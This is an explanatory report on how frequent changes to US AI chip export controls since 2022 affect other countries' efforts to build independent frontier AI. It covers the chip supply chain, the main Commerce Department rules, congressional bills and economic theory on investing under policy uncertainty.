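# How unstable US compute export policy affects other countries' pursuit of independent frontier AI

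## What does independent frontier AI require?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train these models using huge amounts of processing power, called compute, from specialised chips in data centres. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which countries can buy the best chips, and it has rewritten the restrictions many times. In June 2026 it also briefly cut foreigners off from two finished models. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", a loose label for AI infrastructure or models under national control, which often contain foreign parts. Independent frontier AI means, more narrowly, the ability to train and run frontier models without inputs that a foreign government can withhold.

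Chips are the obvious input to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to ship. Very few firms can make good chips, and a large cluster of them uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The paper also lists evasion and "decoupling", in which the target builds its own supply, among the likely side effects of restricting chips.

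### The supply chain, from chip design to a running model

An AI chip starts as a design. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the American company Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest. China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips that year. The US government can directly forbid the American companies to sell their chips abroad.

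Making the chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds them. The US and several of its allies each control exports of chipmaking equipment, so the US depends partly on other governments to restrict access to it.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which dominates leading-edge chipmaking, uses ASML's machines to fabricate nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is also investing heavily in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Although TSMC is not an American firm, US rules restricted Huawei's access to it and forced Huawei into a separate manufacturing chain, so Washington can also cut off access to chip fabrication.

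High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked, very fast memory that sits beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. It now accounts for 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and it may have been the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. The US and its allies restrict its export to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

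TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90%, by value, of the world's supply of both HBM and TSMC's main packaging process in 2025. Even without export controls, a country with its own good chip design would therefore have to compete for the rest.

Data centres and power are the layer Washington controls least, because land, buildings and electricity are mostly local. A one-gigawatt AI data centre, roughly the scale of the largest sites now running, costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. However, servers make up 60% of the lifetime cost, and their chips come from the layers that Washington does control.

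A buyer without a data centre can rent compute. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, mostly rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are subject to US law, but the government's power over foreign customers who rent compute is less settled than its power over chip exports. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that US practice had not generally treated foreign remote access to American software services as an export.

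Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The US first required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect. It can't restrict open-weight models in the same way, because their developers publish the file and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies now lead in releasing open-weight models. Their releases give other countries some protection against US restrictions, although, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, China could restrict the next generation.

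Most users send requests to a model on its developer's servers rather than running the weights themselves, so the developer can cut off their access at any time. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it switched off two models for everybody because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

The layers also differ in how quickly a cut-off does harm. Losing access to a running model hurts a country immediately, whereas a country that loses its chip supply has some time because the chips it already has keep working, though they fall behind as the frontier advances. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

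### How a US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US chip export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. A control is usually a licence requirement rather than a ban. The seller applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show why it should be granted, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who met security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). A change in review policy can therefore greatly alter the supply reaching a country without changing the list of controlled goods.

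An export can need a licence because of the item, the buyer or the location of the buyer's headquarters. For instance, a chip above a set performance level needs one if it is going to a listed country. Sellers also need a licence to ship specified goods to foreign companies and organisations on the Entity List, even if other buyers in the same country can get those goods without one. Under the headquarters rule, a Chinese company's data centre in a third country needs a licence much as one in Shanghai would. BIS had moved this rule into a larger regulation, then announced that it would not enforce that regulation. A year after the announcement, on 31 May 2026, it restated the rule. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that data centres which had received chips without the proper licence could go on using them "until further notice from BIS", so an operator that has spent billions on such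 servers cannot be sure how long it may use them.

US controls also reach goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if specified American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some, which is how Washington could stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. In May 2025 BIS went further, warning that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaching US controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It is doubtful how far BIS could enforce this against a foreign government's own data centre, but a company that also does business in the United States has to take it seriously.

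The quickest instrument is the "is-informed" letter, in which BIS or its parent department tells a single firm that particular transactions now need a licence. The requirement binds that firm without any published rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, which required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

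### Three aims behind one label

Governments that talk about AI independence may want quite different things. The most modest aim is to run models at home, which requires a data centre, chips and open weights. A country's hospitals and ministries could then keep working if a foreign company closed its service. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that most countries think of sovereignty over models in roughly these terms, as the ability to run, modify and govern a model domestically. The chips are still imported, and CNAS observes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

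Training a national model is more ambitious. As of June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects to train models somewhat below the frontier from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. One project produced A.X K1, which a consortium led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. Such a project builds expertise and gives a country a model suited to its own language, but the country still depends on a foreign chip supplier.

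Strictly speaking, no country has trained a frontier model without depending on a foreign chokepoint. The United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and CNAS concludes that no country can fully control the inputs to frontier AI. It is more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard would exclude every country, possibly for a long time. The degree depends on which inputs a foreign government could withhold and how long the country could keep up with the frontier after losing them.

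### What the frontier costs

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. A.X K1 took about 2×10²⁴, or some 250 times less, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per word fragment of training text. Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, and newer models have probably passed it, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. If costs keep rising at that rate, a budget that matches the frontier this year will cover less than a third of the cost next year and about 2% of it in three years.

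Developing a frontier model costs much more than its final training run, because that run follows a long and costly period of experiments. The most expensive single run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimates that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, and plenty of governments could afford that. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took roughly 23% and 12% of research compute spending. A latecomer might skip some of the experiments by copying what already works, which would raise the final run's share of spending. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but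 Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so the data from these three companies don't settle the question.

Spending has risen steeply since. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, and its total bill for compute and infrastructure, which includes serving customers, came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to its filing with the US securities regulator. Outside the ten biggest national spenders, the disclosed sovereign AI investment that CNAS tracks rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars per country.

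Computing power is just as unevenly distributed. Analysts measure it in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Stanford HAI (2026), a university AI institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now has 1.5 million.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. CNAS gives the two countries a combined 90%, citing an earlier count of large computing clusters. The rest of the world therefore has about 18% by the first estimate and 10% by the second. Neither figure measures who controls the machines, and an American cloud company may own a data centre counted in Europe or the Gulf.

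### Strictness and instability

Debate about export controls usually concerns their strictness, meaning how much supply a policy denies on average. Strictness can be roughly measured. For example, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that recent changes to the US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Instability is a separate property, meaning how often the policy changes and how hard the changes are to predict.

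Suppose that a country's companies want 100,000 AI chips a year. Under one policy Washington licenses 50,000 every year and everybody expects it to go on doing so. Under another it tosses a coin each January, and licenses all 100,000 if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Over the long run the two policies deny the same amount, so they are equally strict. But under the steady quota a company can build a data centre of the right size, and a domestic chipmaker can show its bank an unmet demand of 50,000 chips a year. Under the coin toss the data centre may stand half empty, and the chipmaker's market could be twice as large next year or could more or less vanish. Its customers, meanwhile, have a reason to pay extra for a supplier that no foreign government can switch off. (If Washington alternated open and closed years on a published timetable, the policy would change even more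 often than under the coin toss, but buyers could stockpile in the open years and plan around the rest.)

It isn't obvious from the example whether the coin toss leads to more or less domestic chipmaking than the quota. The historical record is messier than the example, because many of the revisions since 2022 changed how much Washington denied while also making its next move harder to predict.

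## How has US export policy on AI computing changed since 2022?

US export policy on AI chips tightened steadily from October 2022 to the spring of 2025. Since then it has loosened at times and tightened at others, and the Commerce Department has twice undone one of its own restrictions within about three months.

### The first chip rules

Earlier US chip controls had mostly targeted individual Chinese companies such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule for the whole of China, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if it was fast both at processing and at exchanging data with other chips. Data exchange speed mattered because developers train large models by splitting the work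 across thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which needed no licence because they exchanged data more slowly, though they processed it about as fast.

A second rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and scrapped the data-exchange test. BIS now measured a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, far above the new limit of 4,800. The rule also tested performance per unit of chip area, which stopped designers from avoiding the TPP limit by making smaller chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too.

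The 2023 rule also extended licensing requirements beyond China to several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to the foreign data centres of Chinese-headquartered companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 rule and cited press reports that further updates would come at least once a year.

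The next big update came in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. After the discovery of TSMC-made silicon in Huawei processors, a further rule in January 2025 required factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

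### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which could keep buying with few limits. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS would deny licenses by default. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Brazil, were in the middle tier. Each had a default quota worth about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or roughly 3% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington.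 American cloud companies approved by BIS could build outside the quotas if they kept most of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies, and Commerce never fully set out what the replacement would be, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

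Sources differ on when the rule ended because Commerce did not formally rescind it until November 2026. For Indian or Polish buyers, the quota ended in May 2025, before it had ever applied. But the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which mattered to Chinese companies abroad because BIS had used it to rewrite an older requirement.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall just under the 2023 limits, and for about 17 months it could sell the chip there without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China now required one, which in practice stopped them. On 14 July, 96 days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales, though by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

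In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, whose leading model has a TPP of about 36,000, do not.

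The conditions are demanding. Sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US order and that making the chips will not take factory capacity American buyers need. Chinese customers must screen anybody who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through US customs, where a separate presidential order imposed a 25% tariff on them.

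The easing applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, so a Chinese developer had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This policy makes more sense as a way to sell chips where the US government can count them and collect a tariff than as a way to limit what Chinese developers can train.

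BIS made the change without notice or public comment. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual procedure, so a foreign buyer may get no official warning before a rule takes effect.

### A year of doubt about Chinese companies abroad

That older requirement was the headquarters rule, in force since November 2023. When Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not say what would happen to existing provisions that the rule had only moved. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that BIS received questions about whether the headquarters rule still applied.

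The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips had applied all along to entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reads the guidance the same way, saying that the pause covered only the new obligations in the Diffusion Rule. That may well be the better legal reading, but by then exporters had shipped chips without licences.

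Other countries also did not learn what would replace the three tiers. The Commerce Department drafted a new global chip rule in 2026 but withdrew it before publication. In June, less than two weeks after the guidance on Chinese companies, the government sent a letter that cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that owned chips abroad, but Chinese companies could also rent chips. BIS had advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could lawfully train a model on H100s in somebody else's data centre.

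*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closes much of this gap. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

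Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a total TPP of 12 million. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, fewer chips than the consortium behind South Korea's A.X K1 used to train it. The rule adds connected sites together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. It also covers chips the operator already has. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence once it starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold.

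Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence. Those without one by then must stop or "face future export restrictions", which the rule leaves largely undefined. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", so operators may disagree with BIS about whether they have already broken the rules.

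The rule separately names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places from which chips are unusually likely to reach China. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence regardless of the final customer, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company that wants to own a cluster therefore needs a US licence, while Microsoft can install the same chips nearby without one. The Diffusion Rule's approval scheme also favoured American cloud companies. Both rules make it easier for a middle-income country to use frontier hardware than to own it.

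The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. The November rule rescinded the Diffusion Rule and so removed the threat of a worldwide licence requirement for most other countries. It restored the older licence requirement for the countries BIS had added in 2023.

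Officials disagreed over the policy in public. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. (An executive order made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI.) Days earlier, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury Secretary had said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion, but that Commerce did not. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. As he left to meet President Xi Jinping, Trump said of the two sides, "They both are acceptable but they are different views."

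### How long each policy lasted

The table classifies the main changes and gives their durations up to 5 December 2026. It includes the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China.

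| Start | Change | Type | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First chip rule for China | Tightening | 13 months, until BIS changed the limits |
| Nov 2023 | New limits, more countries, headquarters rule | Tightening | 3 years so far for the strongest chips |
| Dec 2024 | Controls on memory and more equipment | Tightening | 2 years so far |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tightening | 4 months until non-enforcement, 22 until rescission |
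| Jan 2025 | Presumption about advanced chips at factories | Tightening | 22 months, then stricter |
| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tightening | 3 months |
| May 2025 | Commerce stops short of enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Non-enforcement | 18 months |
| May 2025 | Doubt over Chinese companies abroad | Unclear rule | 12½ months |
| Jul 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Reversal | 6 months, until the H200 rule |
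| Sep 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tightening | 6 weeks |
| Nov 2025 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Reversal | Set for 1 year |
| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Loosening | Nearly 11 months so far |
| 2026 | Withdrawal of the draft global rule | Unclear rule | Draft never in force |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies abroad | Tightening in practice | 6 months so far |
| Nov 2026 | Remote access and five-country rule | Tightening | 2 weeks so far |

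Seven of these policies or periods of uncertainty have clearly ended: the 2022 limits, the period when the Diffusion Rule might have taken effect, the H20 ban, the first H20 licences, the Affiliates Rule before its suspension, the non-enforcement period and the uncertainty over Chinese companies abroad. They lasted a median of six months. A large data centre takes two years to build, so a buyer who planned one around the current policy would usually have seen the policy change well before construction finished. The median exaggerates the instability because it leaves out the policies that are still in force.

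Some important rules have stayed in place. BIS has kept a presumption of denial for the most advanced chips going to China throughout the four years, under both presidents. It treated H100-class chips the same way for 39 months before it eased that policy. Chinese buyers have mostly been unsure about access to chips one or two steps behind the best, while buyers elsewhere have mostly been unsure whether they would need permission at all.

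### Which changes repaired loopholes?

Chip designers and smugglers look for gaps in any export control, so a government has to keep revising its rules for them to remain effective. Frequent revision therefore needn't be a sign of bad policy. BIS calls the data-centre licence "a logical extension of existing controls", and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Morrison Foerster concede that progress since 2022 has come "in fits and starts", but see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls.

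To count as a repair, a rule change should close a gap that buyers were using or could easily use, and it should serve the original rule's purpose. The 2023 limits clearly meet this test because the H800 was a way around the 2022 limits. The factory presumption clearly meets it too. The memory controls meet it on a slightly looser reading, since China needed foreign memory to make substitutes for the chips it could not buy.

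The data-centre part of the November 2026 rule also addresses a real gap, but it came late. BIS had known since 2009 that its rules did not cover rented computing power, and it left this gap open for more than four years after October 2022. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before, after reports of a relationship with a woman who worked at Megaspeed. The gap does not explain why Washington acted in November 2026 rather than in 2023.

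Commerce also caused part of the damage itself. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while Commerce neither enforced nor replaced the Diffusion Rule. The May 2026 guidance cleared up uncertainty that BIS had created. The Diffusion Rule would have put all five countries named in November under quotas from May 2025, so the new licence requirement partly restores controls that Commerce had abandoned 18 months earlier.

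The H20 restriction and the Affiliates Rule are harder to explain as repairs to gaps in the export controls, because the Trump administration dropped the first after 96 days and the second after 42. Each could pass for a repair when it was introduced. The H20 chip was weak at raw processing, but its fast memory suited it to running finished models, and a blacklisted company could obviously buy through a subsidiary. Dropping the restrictions reopened any such gaps. A change of government can't explain the reversals either, because the same administration had imposed both restrictions.

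The H200 decision increased supply rather than repairing the earlier controls. Its supporters argued that selling to China would serve American interests better than refusing to. According to Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne, Nvidia and Huang did much to promote this argument. Even if this strategy is reasonable, it reverses the direction of the earlier rules. Koren now expects policy to swing back towards tighter controls.

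The repair argument therefore explains most of the changes up to April 2025 but few of those since. All six changes in the table up to that month tightened the controls. Of the nine since, three tightened them, four eased or suspended them, and two left people unsure what the rule was. A buyer in 2023 could not have known the details of the next update but could fairly safely have guessed that it would be stricter, and the trade press was guessing when it would come. By 2026, a buyer could not safely guess either the direction or the timing of the next change.

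### What Congress is trying to fix in law

Some members of Congress want to take part of this discretion away from the executive. Three bills are attached to the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Republican Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already presumes it will deny licenses for these chips, so at first the ban would change little about what China can buy. Its main effect would be to stop a president from approving Blackwell sales the way Trump approved H200 sales. It would do more to stabilize policy than to tighten it, though only for the most advanced chips and perhaps only for 18 months. BIS would apparently still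 review H200 sales case by case.

The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, so that exporters could detect smuggling. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, including ASML's, and would press allied governments to align their export controls with US ones.

In July, Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced all three measures that week as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts. In early November, the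 chip measures were still under consideration for the final bill, though the Nvidia scandal had improved their chances, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into its defence bill in 2025, but it failed at this stage, when negotiators left it out of the final text. The present bills have more support. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, says that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed for inclusion in the defence bill,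 since the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Congress must still pass the final text, and the president must sign it.

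## Does uncertainty make a country build early or wait?

A country that buys its AI chips from American companies can fund its own chip industry now or wait to see what the US government does. Building early helps if the US cuts off supply, but if the chips keep coming, the country is left with an expensive factory with few customers. Economists have studied decisions like this since around 1980, mostly for private firms facing uncertain prices or taxes. According to their theory, waiting is usually better, but uncertainty can bring investment forward under some conditions.

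### Why it can pay to wait

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that waiting can be worth more than investing now, even when a project's expected benefits, in today's money, exceed its cost. This happens when the investor can't get the money back and is free to decide later, and it contradicts the rule business students learn, which is to invest whenever expected benefits exceed cost. In the paper's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386.

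The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what an investor gains by delaying an irreversible investment until more information arrives. This value can be large. McDonald and Siegel's simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* suggest that, under reasonable assumptions, it may pay to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

The gain from waiting comes entirely from avoiding bad outcomes. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke derived the rule that an investor should commit now only if delay costs more than the probability that the investment will soon look like a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Making the good outcome better doesn't change the comparison. If the high price in Pindyck's example were $200 instead of $150, investing now and waiting would each be worth $250 more, and waiting would still be ahead by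 $86.

A company that makes substitutes for American chips stands to lose if Washington lets those chips back into its market. The chance of even tighter controls gives it no reason to delay investment. Until April 2025, every major revision tightened the rules, so a Chinese chipmaker could regard further changes as mostly good news. The H20 and H200 reversals showed that Washington might also loosen the rules, which should make the chipmaker more hesitant to invest.

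Bernanke also describes a case quite similar to export controls. An economy that imports its energy faces a new cartel of energy exporters, which may or may not last. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy, buy machines that save it, or leave their money idle. They can't convert one kind of machine into the other. Each year that the cartel survives, they think it more likely to survive the next. At first they ignore it and keep buying machines that use a lot of energy. As they start to take the cartel seriously, they stop investing altogether, even though either machine would earn more than idle money. Once they are fairly sure that the cartel will last, they put all their savings into energy-saving machines at once. If importers of AI chips behave the same way, a pause in their investment wouldn't show that they had given up on independence.

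Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, looks at government reforms that investors think might not last. Their doubt acts like a tax on investment, equal to the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the cost of moving capital into the favoured industry and back out. If that cost is three quarters of the capital, a 10% chance of reversal deters as much investment as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return, which is more than twice a normal real interest rate. A 50% chance would be like a tax of 37.5 points, which few factories earn enough to cover.

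A reform that investors doubt will last can do worse than no reform. With the same moving costs, a reform that raises returns by 10 percentage points attracts extra investment only if investors think its yearly chance of collapse is below 13.3%. The same arithmetic applies to export controls, because they protect foreign chipmakers from American competition. A moderately strict control that everyone expects to last could do more for foreign chipmaking than a complete ban that might end next year.

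### The cost of being caught without supply

Suppose that domestic capacity costs 100 and takes a year to build, and that the discount rate is 10%. There is a 50% chance that Washington will permanently cut off access to US compute next year. If it does, the capacity is worth 20 a year from then on. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

Building now is worth 0 on average. If access closes, the capacity yields 20 a year starting next year, which is worth 200 today. The chance of closure is one half, so the expected value is 100, which equals the cost of building. A government that waits will build only if access closes. It then spends 100 on capacity worth 200, for a gain of 100 next year, or 91 in today's money. With a half chance of that gain, waiting is worth 45 on average.

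If access closes, the early builder gains 100 and the late builder gains 91, so building early makes little difference. If access stays open, the early builder loses 100 and the late builder loses nothing. With these numbers, building now makes sense only if a closure is at least about 92% likely.

However, the calculation assumes that the country gets through the year between the cut-off and the finished factory without serious harm. Hospitals, banks or the armed forces might lose systems they depend on. If the extra damage that year exceeds 100, building now is better than waiting at a 50% chance of closure. The chance needed to justify building now falls to 34% if the damage is 200 and 18% if it is 500, so domestic capacity can be worth building as insurance even when closure is unlikely.

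Insurance against losing access is a better reason for a country to keep open-weight models and a data centre at home than to build a chip factory, because a country that loses its chip supply can keep using the chips it has. The models and data centre are also far cheaper than a factory.

Building after a cut-off may also cost more than building before it, because Washington tends to restrict chipmaking machines along with chips. If capacity cost 150 after a cut-off instead of 100, waiting would be worth 23. At 200, waiting would be worth nothing, even if a cut-off before the country had built capacity did no extra damage. A government that fears a cut-off has a good reason to import the machines while it can, before it knows whether it will need them.

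### Sudden changes and long construction times

Economists often model uncertainty as a price or tax that drifts up and down in small random steps, as share prices do. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares this with a tax policy that stays fixed for a while and then jumps. When policy jumps, expecting a switch reduces the gain from delay, so more uncertainty can lead firms to invest sooner. For example, a firm has a reason to invest now if the government may abolish its tax credit next year.

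Export controls also change abruptly, since a shipment either needs a licence or doesn't. A buyer with access today therefore has a reason to order chips, memory and machines before the next rule takes effect. This mainly favours buying more American chips, and it favours domestic chipmaking only to the extent that a domestic factory needs imported equipment. A buyer that already lacks access may instead delay paying for a substitute if it expects the US to ease the controls.

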